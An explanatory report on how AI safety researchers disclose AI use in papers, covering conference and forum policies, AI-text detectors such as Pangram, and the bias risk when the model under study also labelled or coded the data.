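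- the recommended tasks for which they used it, and optional ones if they wish
- how they reviewed the AI's work, for example that two authors tested the generated code
- their acceptance of responsibility for the final content, including anything AI helped to produce

The example section in ICLR's 2027 policy follows this template almost word for word, but ICLR's lists are stricter. ICLR moved experiment design, translation, data cleaning and qualitative analysis from recommended to required, and it has no optional list.

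The template asks researchers to list the tasks they did not use AI for, although respondents wanted this information least. There is a case for keeping the list, because it is easier to hold someone to an explicit denial than to silence. A more serious weakness for safety research is that the template has no place to name the model. The name matters in a safety paper because one of the main commercial models may be the model under study, even though Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that readers may see these models as roughly interchangeable.

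Their own statement is a fair example of the template. They disclose that Claude Code helped speed up the program that extracted the statements, that they checked the code by hand, and that they did not use AI for any of the three mandatory tasks. They do not say which model ran inside Claude Code. Gemini, which labelled all their data, appears in the methods and limitations but not in the statement. This division is reasonable because Gemini was an instrument of the study and Claude Code was an assistant, but a reader of the statement alone would miss the more important tool.

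### Every use, or only what could change a result

The different rules reflect two views of what disclosure is for. On one view, authors should disclose every use of AI. Apart from the duty to give credit, the best argument for this is that authors are poor judges of which uses mattered. The researchers in the invented study might honestly have described the script that reads the labels as routine help. If they were allowed to leave out routine help, readers would never learn about the script.

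A disclosure rule with exceptions also makes a missing statement hard to interpret. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a paper has no statement, its authors may have used no AI, used it only in minor ways, chosen to hide it, or never considered the question. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that a full statement can also serve as evidence for authors whom detection software wrongly flags for breaking a policy, and ICLR hopes that detailed statements will show how AI is changing research.

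The other view is that authors should disclose only what could affect the findings. The ICLR statements support this, since almost all of them mention polishing the text, which readers have to look past to find out about the experiments. Authors don't list all the other software they use, and a special rule for AI can stigmatise harmless uses such as language help. It can also make disclosure a formality. In 2025, NeurIPS asked authors to report writing help in a separate survey, which let it collect this information without putting it in the papers.

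The two views agree about most research tasks but disagree about whether to trust the authors' judgement of what is important. The answer depends on what readers can see for themselves. They can see a paragraph that a language model has made clumsy or wrong, but not a script that drops answers. It therefore makes sense for a safety paper to disclose all AI work on data, code, labels, analysis and interpretation, however routine it seemed, and to give language help one sentence at most. The test should be whether a result could change if the AI had done the task badly. Whether the authors believe it did the task well belongs in their account of the checks.

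### Proposals for a common standard

Weaver and colleagues prepared their paper for a consultation that grew out of the 2026 World Conference on Research Integrity and is meant to produce one standard for all fields. The second of three rounds runs from July to October 2026, so everything in the paper is still a proposal.

Their threshold lies between the two views. Authors should disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. To apply this threshold, authors ask whether a colleague in the field would reasonably need to know about the AI to understand how they did the work or to judge its reliability. A decision authors hand to an AI counts even if a person later confirms it. Many small uses can also add up to a substantive one. Spellchecking, grammar correction and formatting generally fall below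 the threshold.

This works well for coding agents. Authors can argue under the NeurIPS rule that an agent is a standard tool, but that argument fails here because a reader would still need to know who decided how to treat an unreadable label.

The proposal divides research into 18 tasks. One covers generating, refining and auditing computer code, so authors who only tick it don't show whether AI wrote the code, checked it, or did both. Interpreting results, which is on ICLR's required list, has no category of its own. Authors can avoid both problems by adding a short description, which the proposal allows.

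Weaver and colleagues have not settled where a paper should disclose its use of AI. Describing each use in the methods section puts it in context but scatters the information through the paper. A separate statement is easier to find and compare, but may leave out the detail that makes it useful. Safety papers often need both. The methods section is the natural place to describe a judge model, because the model's labels are measurements. The statement can then mention the judge briefly and refer readers to that section.

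They also ask whether journals should require a statement from everyone, including authors who used no AI. Many journals already require authors to declare when they have no conflicts of interest. The equivalent for AI would be a sentence confirming that the authors made no other substantive use of it. This would remove the ambiguity when a paper doesn't mention AI use, but it would give authors and publishers another form to deal with. Authors can also add the sentence voluntarily.

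Participants in the consultation agree that AI cannot be an author and that humans are responsible for the content, but they disagree on whether every paper should say so. Some think a public declaration makes authors more careful. Others consider it redundant because authors already accept responsibility when they submit. The 95 identical ICLR statements support the sceptics, since each included a full declaration.

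Details of the checks are harder to copy from another paper. Weaver and colleagues offer sample wordings, from a general assurance that the authors reviewed all AI-generated content to a statement that one named author reran every analysis and compared it with the raw data. They also ask whether authors should disclose what they could *not* check. This much documentation is worth the effort for a paper that reports a model to be safe, though some consider it an excessive burden, because a reader who knows which parts nobody checked can decide how far to rely on the rest.

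The planned standard covers only peer-reviewed articles. Much safety research appears as preprints, blog posts and system cards, and the standard would apply to those only if the people publishing them chose to adopt it.

### When the model under study also did the work

Neither the ICLR and NeurIPS rules nor the 18 proposed tasks prompt authors to say whether their AI tool is related to what they are studying. In most fields it could not be, since a chemist who uses Claude to plot a reaction, for example, isn't studying Claude. But the overlap is common in safety research. Claude models helped to test themselves in the work by Anthropic and by Shen and colleagues, for instance. Readers need to know about such overlap to judge the evidence.

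The risk of using the tested model in the research depends on the task. If the model wrote code, others can find the mistakes once the authors publish it. If it labelled training data, the labels may reflect its own habits, and a model trained on them may learn those habits along with the intended behaviour. Favouritism in grading is the hardest to detect from the released files, because each grade can look reasonable on its own.

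Using a different model from the same developer reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the two models may share training data and methods, and so may have the same blind spots. In the statement, the authors should therefore identify both models, explain how they are related, describe what the assistant did, and report any check by a person or by a model from another developer. If there was no such check, they should say so.

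*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is a good test of how much a careful statement can achieve. Zhu collected 43 versions of the frameworks in which twelve AI developers promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and act on the results. He compared successive versions, commitment by commitment. Where a developer had published an account of its revision, he checked whether the account disclosed each material change. Of 392 such changes, 64% were silent on his strict measure, meaning that the account either omitted the change or mentioned only the general area. On a lenient measure that counts only complete omissions, 30% were silent. Across all the revisions he traced, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

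The study required a judgement on each of 710 commitments, and Claude models did much of this coding. In a separate section on the use of generative AI, Zhu lists his own work, including defining the measure, writing the coding rules and drafting the paper. He then names the models he used, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They assisted with the first round of coding, repeated it to test its reliability, checked references, generated tables and suggested corrections to his text. He refers readers to the paper's description of the reliability checks and to a published log of the AI's work, and takes full responsibility. Probably few of the 13,867 statements from ICLR and EMNLP were as informative.

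The statement is less exact about the human checks. Zhu writes that he critically reviewed every model output before using it. According to the methods section, he individually adjudicated 244 of the 710 rows and accepted the other 466 after spot-checking 45. He later re-examined 249 rows on which repeated runs had disagreed with the existing codes. At least 172 rows therefore received no individual adjudication, and more if these groups overlapped. Three further runs had agreed with the codes on those rows, but they used the same Claude model. Zhu may have read all the rows less closely, but a reader of the statement alone would expect more human checking than the methods describe.

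Zhu also does not comment, in the statement or among the limitations, on the coder's connection to the subject. Anthropic makes Claude, which coded the data, and is one of the twelve developers studied. Its two traced revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes, or 42%. Zhu names Anthropic as the maker of the models, so an attentive reader can work out the connection. The second coders were also Claude models, so they could not provide an outside comparison. Zhu acknowledges as his most serious limitation that no person other than himself coded the data.

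Zhu's published numbers allow a rough check for favouritism. In the final codes, 88% of Anthropic's traced changes are coded as weakening, removing or relocating a commitment, compared with 67% for the other developers. A bias towards Anthropic would produce the opposite pattern. The silent share is similar on the strict measure, at 62% for Anthropic and 66% for the others, but lower for Anthropic on the lenient measure, at 24% compared with 35%. This difference may be due to Anthropic's accounts of its revisions, which were by far the longest, or to a lenient coder, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. A person or a model from another developer could help settle the question by coding the sample of fifty commitments that he released for this purpose.

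Two more sentences in the statement would have disclosed that the developer of the coding models is among the developers studied and accounts for 42% of the changes, and that no model from another developer had coded any of the data.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far AI has automated its research and disclosed that its own models had made the ratings. Readers can see from this disclosure where bias could have entered, but measuring any bias requires comparing the ratings with those made by people or unrelated models.

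### Two statements for the invented study

Suppose that the two authors of the invented study trained and tested a model called Alder 2. Their coding agent ran on Alder 3, from the same developer, and the judge was Finch 1, from a different one. All these names are invented. The authors could write this:

> We used AI tools to help with coding and to polish the text. We reviewed all AI-generated content and take full responsibility for the paper.

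This statement is vague, although it mentions the tasks, the human oversight and the acceptance of responsibility, which are the things most survey respondents wanted. An adequate statement would look more like this:

> A coding agent (Alder Code 4.2, running Alder 3, March and April 2026) wrote the code that trained the model, sent the prompts, read the judge's labels and computed the totals. It also proposed a rule for judge replies without a readable label. Before the first run, we replaced this with our own rule, which counts such replies separately. We did not use AI to form the hypothesis, write the prompts or interpret the results. Alder 3 comes from the same developer as Alder 2, the model we trained and tested. The judge, Finch 1, comes from a different developer and labelled all 2,400 answers (see Methods). Author A read every change to the code. Author B wrote 20 judge replies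 with their correct labels, and the script read all 20 correctly. Working separately, we both labelled a random 60 of the 1,200 answers from after the training and agreed with the judge on all of them. Its error rate on those answers could still be as high as 4.9%. We have not checked any labels from before the training by hand, and nobody outside the project has reviewed the training code. Our repository contains the transcripts of all agent sessions, with passwords removed. A chat model corrected our grammar. We take responsibility for the whole paper, including the code that the agent wrote.

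"Assist with coding" could mean anything from fixing a typo to building the experiment. The second statement lists the programs, so a reader knows that a mistake by the agent could have affected both the training and the count. It also reports a decision about measurement that the agent proposed and the authors changed, which a list of programs would not show.

Naming the tool, the model and the dates lets readers tell whether the paper is at risk if somebody later discovers that Alder 3 tends to make a particular mistake. If the disclosure were only "AI tools", readers would have to ask the authors, who might not have kept a record.

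Unlike the vague statement, the adequate one discloses that the agent's model and the tested model come from the same developer. It also discloses that the judge comes from a different one. This is partly reassuring, because the labels came from an unrelated model. A sceptical reader would also know to check the code, where a blind spot shared by the agent's model and the tested model could have caused errors.

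The authors list only three tasks for which they say they did not use AI, and all three bear on the result. A longer list would take up space without helping readers evaluate the finding.

The statement "Reviewed all AI-generated content" is almost impossible to test, because it could describe a week of work or a glance. If a statement instead describes a test with 20 replies and a check of 60 labelled answers, an outsider can repeat the test or draw and label another 60 answers. Giving the error rate that the sample cannot rule out also helps keep readers from taking 60 correct labels as proof that the judge is perfect.

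The most useful sentence in the statement may be the admission that nobody has checked a sample of the labels from before the training, because those are half of the labels behind the fall from 34% to 21%.

Both statements accept responsibility in nearly the same words. The first relies mostly on that sentence, which any author could have written about any paper, while the second also shows readers what the authors did before they signed.

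The second statement is more than 200 words, while most authors at EMNLP wrote one or two sentences. Space is not much of an obstacle, since ICLR 2027 will not count the section towards the page limit. NeurIPS wants important uses of agents included in the description of the experimental setup. That description does count towards the limit, but authors can put the main facts there and the rest in an appendix.

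## Labelling AI-written prose and testing whether disclosure is honest

Much AI safety research appears first on internet forums, which have no submission form. The two main ones, LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, both introduced new rules on AI in 2026. Conferences ask authors about AI use in tasks such as coding and analysis, but the forums' rules are mostly about who worded the text.

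### LessWrong's labelled blocks

LessWrong used to let authors put model-written text in labelled collapsible sections, a format that *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* illustrates. In the rest of a post, authors who wrote with AI had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they had not verified, and avoid the typical AI assistant style. The last condition amounted to a ban, which the moderators enforced fairly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against established ones.

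*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announced a new policy in March 2026. Authors must put text that a language model wrote or substantially edited in a block that names the model, even if a person edited the model's text afterwards. They don't have to label their own text after light editing by a model, or facts and arguments that they found with a model's help, as long as they use their own words. Code is exempt.

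The policy does not define "substantially". In the comments, a moderator placed the line somewhere between changing scattered sentences, which is fine, and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs, which is not. The site also runs a detector on posts and automatically rejects those that score above a threshold. This used to apply only to new users, but the moderators extended it to established ones and planned to lower the threshold.

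The main argument behind the policy comes from *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025). Readers cannot check most of what they read, so they rely on the writer having good reasons for it. A writer who makes a claim stakes some reputation on it. Readers can remember whether that person's earlier claims were right, ask for the evidence, and find out how confident the writer is. They can also trace claims to their origin and notice, for example, that two accusers got their story from the same person. None of this works if a model produced the sentence and nobody holds the belief it expresses. TsviBT concludes that people should not share model-written text as though a person had written it.

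TsviBT also claims that the language models of 2025 don't have the kind of thoughts behind their words that readers want to engage with. The moderators take no position on this, because either way a model's text is not the testimony of the person who posts it. They compare posting such text as one's own to plagiarism, which misleads readers about what the author believes as well as who deserves credit. An author who is asked why they are so sure of a claim may reread it and realize they are not sure of it.

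Heavy editing can have the same effect. Models often add a qualifier or swap a word, and authors tend to skim the smooth result without noticing that the meaning has changed. In the invented study, "the judge labelled fewer answers as sycophantic" could become "the model is less sycophantic", a stronger claim that is true only if the judge is reliable.

The argument is most convincing for things only the author can vouch for, such as whether anyone read the transcripts or how much a result surprised the team. It matters less for a table of results, because readers can check the table against the data no matter who typed it.

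### Neel Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected in the comments. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result until he is happy with it. By his reading, the policy would have required him to label several of his most popular posts as model output, which readers would have taken as a sign that the posts were worthless. He said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere.

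Nanda suggested that authors choose a tag for how much a model had contributed. Someone replied that a post tagged as half AI-written would still not work as testimony, because LessWrong posts often contain phrases like "I was surprised by X" and readers would not know which of these experiences the author had. Nanda then proposed a declaration that the author stands by the content as much as if they had written it themselves. He added that he would cut any model-written text that he considered false testimony.

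A moderator agreed that he applied roughly the same standard, but he had found authors surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it, including some with high reputations on the site. He offered to review individual posts before publication and exempt those that passed. For Nanda's own posts, the moderators accepted light editing of dictated text and noted that all four posts he had linked scored 0.0 on the site's detector.

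Nanda won his own case partly because his posts read and scored like human writing, which does not show whether he believed what they said. An author can type every word of a post without checking any of it, or carefully endorse a paragraph that a model drafted. The moderators still have a practical reason to rely on style, since they have to sort many submissions and do not trust authors' own assessments. But the absence of a block is no evidence that anyone checked the claims.

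### What the exemptions leave unreported

Suppose the researchers in the invented study publish it on LessWrong and write every sentence themselves. The policy exempts code, so they can comply fully without mentioning their coding agent. The exemption makes sense for a rule about testimony, since nobody reads a script as a statement of its author's beliefs. But in an empirical post, the reliability of the reported numbers depends on the code.

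The exemption for research help has a similar weakness. LessWrong's moderators featured a post about solar storms whose author had used language models in the research. One commenter cared far more about which facts came from a model than about which words did, and suggested flagging any of those facts that nobody had independently verified. Another saw little difference between using a model this way and using a search engine carelessly. A reader reported that an expert considered most of the post's plasma physics wrong. A moderator who had defended the post then conceded that it probably contained more errors than he would have wanted, but he still thought that its main thesis held and that most complaints about the use of models missed the point.

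Authors can disclose their AI use voluntarily. A moderator told Nanda that he was welcome to add a note on how he had used models, although the policy did not require it. For an empirical post, the AI-use statement authors would write for a conference is enough.

### The EA Forum's change of mind

The EA Forum first tried to get authors to disclose AI writing themselves. In February 2026, Fairless asked for such a norm in *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure*. One reader replied that this was like asking whether an author had used Microsoft Word or a typewriter, since the author is responsible for the claims either way. Fairless answered that when somebody presents 80 pages of calculations, the reader wants to know if their calculator makes random errors, even though the author should have checked the results.

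The *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026), written by Tremlett and Francis and adopted on 7 May, required authors to disclose substantial AI writing at the top of the post. One commenter worried that authors would avoid AI so they wouldn't have to disclose it, even where it would have improved their posts. One of the policy's two writers replied that slightly discouraging the use of AI for final drafts was part of the intention.

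The rule lasted eight weeks. According to the moderators, some careful users disclosed AI use although they had used it only for research or not at all, while others posted low-effort AI text under a note falsely claiming that they had substantially edited it and endorsed it.

On 3 July, the forum dropped the requirement and began labelling posts automatically with Pangram, a commercial detector that its moderators had already been using to settle doubtful cases. Depending on its score, a post gets no label or is marked as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the score thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text will go unlabelled. Authors can see the label in advance by saving a draft, and they can dispute it.

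Automatic labels remove the advantage of lying about who worded a post, because an author's description no longer affects the label. But an author who wants to hide AI writing can use the preview to revise a draft until the label disappears. The forum also lost disclosures about AI use in research, which its moderators considered unnecessary but which readers of an empirical safety post need most.

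### The NeurIPS position paper track

A detector's result has more serious consequences at a conference. NeurIPS (2026) required authors submitting to its 2026 position paper track, which publishes arguments about the field, to write the final paper substantially themselves. They could use AI in the research, but could use it on the text only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. They also had to declare how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule.

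The organisers then ran all the submissions through Pangram. Pangram divides a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags it if the probability is above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its passages that are flagged. With these settings, 273 of the 969 submissions scored 100%.

A long passage can be flagged because of a few AI-written sentences, so the organisers repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words. The share of submissions that scored at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The shorter passages also made Pangram less sensitive. Of ten papers that the organisers had ChatGPT write as a test, all scored 100% on the original settings, but only seven reached 90% on the new ones. The organisers accepted this loss in order to accuse fewer people wrongly, and set these thresholds:

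| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had several single-author submissions, at least one of them above this threshold, or had another rejected submission | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | The authors had declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Evidence required | 123 |

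In total, they rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review and without an ordinary right of appeal. For the other 123, authors had until 15 June to show that they had followed the rule. They needed a version history that included the paper before AI was involved, right after the heaviest AI edits, and in its final form. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the result.

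NeurIPS tested Pangram for errors beforehand. The organisers ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability, all of which predate ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more. They also took a 100-word passage from each of ten of these papers and had GPT 5.5 alter it in various ways. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses, such as writing a passage from a one-sentence plan, and none of the permitted ones. It never flagged a passage that a person had begun and the model had completed if the model's share was 20% or less.

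The first of these tests is good evidence that Pangram rarely flags papers written without AI. The second is too small to show whether Pangram flags authors who used AI as the rule allowed. Even if it wrongly flagged a quarter of heavily copy-edited passages, a test of ten would show no errors about 6% of the time. Under the second row of thresholds, one mistake could also lead to others, because wrongly rejecting a paper lowered the threshold for rejecting its authors' other papers.

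### What a detector can show

Even a perfect detector could only establish whether a person or a model worded a text. Suppose one team lets an agent design, program and analyse a study and then writes the paper itself, while another does all the research but has a model draft the paper from its notes. The detector would score the first paper as 0% AI-written and the second as close to 100%, although readers have much more reason to ask about the use of AI in the first.

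Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same disclosure statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. They ran it through Pangram, which flagged it as AI-generated. If Pangram is right, a model wrote the statement, which says that models only polished the writing. This result is not evidence about who designed or programmed any of the 95 studies.

Real detectors also wrongly flag papers written by people. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 10 of every 1,000 human-written papers. The share of flags that are wrong depends on how many AI-written papers there are as well. If 100 AI-written papers are added to those 1,000 and the detector catches 80, it flags about 90 papers in total, and about one in nine of them is human-written. If only 10 are added and it catches 8, more than half of the roughly 18 flagged papers are human-written.

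The best independent measurement of the actual rate comes from Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They tested Pangram 3.3.2, the version NeurIPS used, on 5,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in *PNAS*, a general science journal. It flagged one. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives for either Pangram or its competitor GPTZero among 200 human-written texts, which included research abstracts, news articles and Reddit posts. Small tests like this leave room for a much higher rate:

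| Test of Pangram | Human-written texts | Wrongly flagged | Expected false accusations per 1,000 papers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts | 1 | 0.2 (up to 1.1) |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 mixed texts | 0 | 0 (up to 18) |
| NeurIPS | 159 papers | 0 | 0 (up to 23) |

At the false-positive rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured, Pangram would wrongly flag fewer than one of the 969 NeurIPS submissions if people had written them all. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would explain only about ten of the 273 that scored 100%. Most of those papers therefore almost certainly contained a lot of AI-generated text.

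The rate may be higher for other kinds of writing and for milder verdicts. *PNAS* abstracts have been edited, and Nakajima and Mizuno cite research in which detectors flagged non-native English speakers more often. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero rarely labelled human-written essays as "AI", but Pangram made many more errors when the researchers also counted the label "mixed". The EA Forum's "partly AI-written" label may have the same problem. Detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled as AI-written and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero gave a different verdict on 118 of the 1,000, and Pangram had labelled 108 of those as AI-written.

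The larger problem now is AI text that detectors miss. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite the same 400 abstracts and ran the results through the detector Pangram. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026. The likely reason, which they found by training their own detectors, is that a detector learns the vocabulary of the models in its training data and can fail when a new model uses different words. Their detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse Glimmer's rewrites, while the one trained on Muse Glimmer itself caught 97.4%.

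More training did not fully solve this. Running 23 detectors side by side, one for each model, caught nearly everything but flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8%, but missed a third of Muse Glimmer's rewrites. The tests did not include Anthropic's Claude models, which many safety researchers use. Pangram's maker withdrew version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, so a conference that relies on a newer version needs new measurements.

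An unflagged text is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it. A flag from Pangram is fairly strong evidence of AI wording, at least for edited scientific prose, but an organiser should still give the author a chance to respond.

### What honesty costs

Authors seem to leave much of their AI use undisclosed. He and Bu (2026) compared disclosure in journals with statistical signs of AI use in the text. According to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, they found that about 40 papers in early 2025 showed such signs for every one that disclosed AI use. Not all authors who failed to disclose were dishonest, since some journals exempt light language editing from disclosure. Statistical signs in the text also cannot show whether researchers used a coding agent, so the ratio may be quite different for AI use in experiments.

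One reason authors don't disclose AI use is that disclosure can damage their standing. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people place less trust in those who disclose AI use. Other experiments suggest that readers mark down AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing. But when machine-learning experts rated abstracts, those who knew which ones involved AI gave higher ratings than those who had to guess. None of these studies tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper.

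*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* tested this for AI reviewers. The researchers replaced only the text of the AI-use section in 150 submissions to ICLR 2027. The versions reported no AI use, AI help with the writing, AI-written code, AI help with the research, or an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments and drafted the paper under the authors' review. The most extreme version named AI as the sole author of everything. Five language models from Anthropic and Google, and a system called Jev that outputs probabilities instead of text, produced 23,652 reviews.

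Writing help, code and research help made no significant difference to the ratings. Average changes were between −0.07 and +0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the data rule out an average loss of more than about 0.2 points for any reviewer. The agent statement significantly lowered the ratings of three reviewers. Gemini 4 Argon took off 0.48 points when it gave only a rating and 0.32 when it wrote a review first. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took off 0.19 and 0.13 respectively, and Jev took off 0.11. All six reviewers gave lower ratings when AI had done everything.

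Small penalties can still decide whether a conference accepts a paper. The researchers simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer ranks all the papers and the top 27.4% get in. They then added the agent statement to one accepted paper at a time, used a review of that version, and checked whether the paper dropped out. A paper can also drop out on a second review when the statement hasn't changed, so they subtracted the share that dropped out in a repeat review with no AI disclosed. For the three reviewers that penalised agents, the statement raised the share of accepted papers that dropped out by 8 to 18 percentage points. For Jev, the increase was 13 points, but it rose to 77 when the researchers ranked papers by Jev's probability-weighted average rating instead of its most likely rating. The average gives a finer scale that puts many papers close to the cut-off, so a slight drop can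 push a paper below it.

These results are preliminary and narrower than the headline suggests. To save money, the researchers did not test Sonnet and Argon on the statements about code and research help. The finding that disclosing such help carries no penalty therefore rests on the other four reviewers, three of which did not significantly penalise the agent statement either. The study tested only one wording for each level of AI use, and the agent statement was blunter than most real ones. It included no OpenAI models and took all its papers from one conference. Real decisions also involve several reviewers and a human chair. The simulation assumes that only one paper at a time discloses using an agent. If every paper did, a uniform penalty would leave the ranking unchanged.

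### Rules that reward honesty

An author whose agent ran the experiments has little reason to disclose this if reviewers may mark the paper down and nobody can check. The problem is worst when a rule relies on the author's word and attaches a penalty or warning to disclosure, as the first version of the EA Forum's rule did.

Many researchers disclose AI use honestly when the question is specific. Only 16% of the 2026 ICLR statements mentioned code. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* found that after ICLR made the section mandatory and listed the tasks to report, 98 of 159 statements described more than help with writing and similar chores, and 24 described research that AI had done largely on its own. The sample is small, and greater use of agents probably explains part of the change. But a mandatory section also makes honest authors stand out less, because everyone has to write one.

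Conferences can also reduce the penalty for honesty by changing who reads the disclosure statement and when. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* suggests that conferences consider hiding the statement from AI reviewers. Human reviewers of safety papers need it to decide which code and labels to check, but they could give a first rating before seeing it. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose hiding only disclosures of language help during review, because these can reveal that an author is not a native English speaker.

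The penalty for a false statement also matters. At NeurIPS, a paper that scored between 50% and 80% on an AI-text detector could be rejected if its authors had denied or not declared AI use, but not on that score alone if they had declared it. This rule makes honesty the safer choice, and it works because the detector gives the organisers some evidence about the wording besides the authors' own statement.

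For code and analysis, the closest equivalent is the transcript. A conference could ask a random sample of authors for their transcripts and compare them with the AI-use statements. Suppose disclosing an agent raises the risk of rejection by 13 percentage points, as it did for Jev, and the conference checks one paper in 20 and always detects a false statement. To remove the incentive to lie, the penalty would have to be at least 2.6 times as bad as a rejection (0.13 divided by 0.05), for example a ban on submitting for several years. If the conference checked one paper in five, a penalty less severe than a rejection would be enough. Authors can delete or edit transcripts before handing them over, so the check works only if they had to deposit the files, or hashes of them, before knowing who would be chosen.

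## Deciding who answers for each claim

Even when authors describe their agent's work honestly, some of their claims may be wrong. If a reader of the invented study finds that the agent's script miscounted the labels, someone has to explain how that happened, produce the files, correct the paper and accept the damage to their reputation.

### Why journals do not accept models as authors

Many journals follow the authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), including some outside medicine. An author must meet all four:

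1. They contributed substantially to the design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. They drafted the paper or revised it critically.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, and to make sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

A coding agent can come close to meeting the first two. For *Strangers to Themselves*, Claude Code ran experiments, proposed new ones and drafted text, and a person who did as much could expect to be listed as an author. The obstacle is accountability. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, said in 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. AI tools are not legal entities, so they also cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright.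 The ICMJE tells journals not to list chatbots as authors, for much the same reason.

A person should answer for each claim in a paper, even though a model can often explain its code better than the researcher who asked for it. The session that produced the code ends, a later session has access only to what the researchers saved, and the developer may withdraw the model. Penalties such as conference bans and grant repayment can't be applied to a model. Readers can learn to distrust a model that overclaims, but a person will still need to correct the paper.

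### A conference that asked for AI authors

Banning AI authors gives researchers a reason to play down how much of the work a model did. This concern was part of the case for Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025. Its organisers required every paper to have an AI system as first author and also used AI systems as reviewers. They wanted to see in the open what such systems could do, and they asked the human co-authors to describe how they and the AI had divided the work.

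The conference accepted 48 of more than 300 submissions. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who helped review them, found the papers she read technically correct but neither interesting nor important. The experiment made AI contributions visible, which most conferences had failed to do. The first-author position recorded who had done the work, as an AI-use statement also can, but it did not make anyone new responsible for the results.

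In June 2025, a paper that listed an AI model as an author made some claims that turned out to be wrong. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* was a reply to researchers at Apple, who had reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on harder puzzles. It appeared on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, and listed "C. Opus", a Claude model, as first author and Alex Lawsen as second. The reply correctly pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution.

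The reply also claimed that models had run out of space on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 2^*N* − 1 moves with *N* disks. In its formula, the length of the answer grew with the square of the number of moves. At five tokens (short pieces of text) per move, a list of the 1,023 moves for ten disks takes about 5,000 tokens, but the formula gives more than five million. Although Claude was the first author, only Lawsen could explain that he had meant the reply as a joke and that it contained errors, which he did after it had spread widely.

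### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv does not allow authors to list AI tools as co-authors. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of its contents, however they were produced. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who neglect this duty. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check a language model's output, they face a one-year ban. He made the announcement on X, and FlowingData (2026) suggested that arXiv put it on its own website as well. arXiv's written enforcement rules provide for suspensions but set no standard length.

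Dietterich's examples of what would trigger the ban were references to nonexistent papers, a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, and a note telling the author to replace illustrative data with real numbers. Using AI would not in itself trigger the ban, and neither would a wrong result.

A detection program flags suspect papers, and readers can report ones it misses (CERN Courier, 2026). A moderator has to find the evidence, and the section chair has to confirm it (The Next Web, 2026). A single offence is enough for a penalty. Authors can appeal, although under arXiv's general enforcement rules an appeal will not always be available.

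Dietterich also said that after the year, arXiv would accept an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them. Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes Luca Ambrogioni, an AI researcher, who objected that this amounted to a lifetime ban for what might be one careless copying mistake. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder practice to CERN Courier. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and in a number of cases arXiv will then require peer-reviewed papers, but it typically lifts this condition after three.

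The ban normally applies to every author who agreed to be on the paper. arXiv treats adding a colleague without asking as serious misconduct and would generally refer it to the institutions involved. It makes an exception for collaborations of thousands of people, relying on the collaboration to find and punish the member who posted the paper without clearance, though it may suspend that person too.

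Smaller teams get no such exception. James Miller, an economist quoted by Futurism, asked what an author should do about a citation in a language they cannot read or on a technical subject that only a co-author understands. In an article republished by ScienceAlert (2026), Vitomir Kovanovic called it harsh to ban dozens or hundreds of specialists over one person's invented reference. He pointed out that arXiv has no equivalent penalty for poor evidence or illogical arguments.

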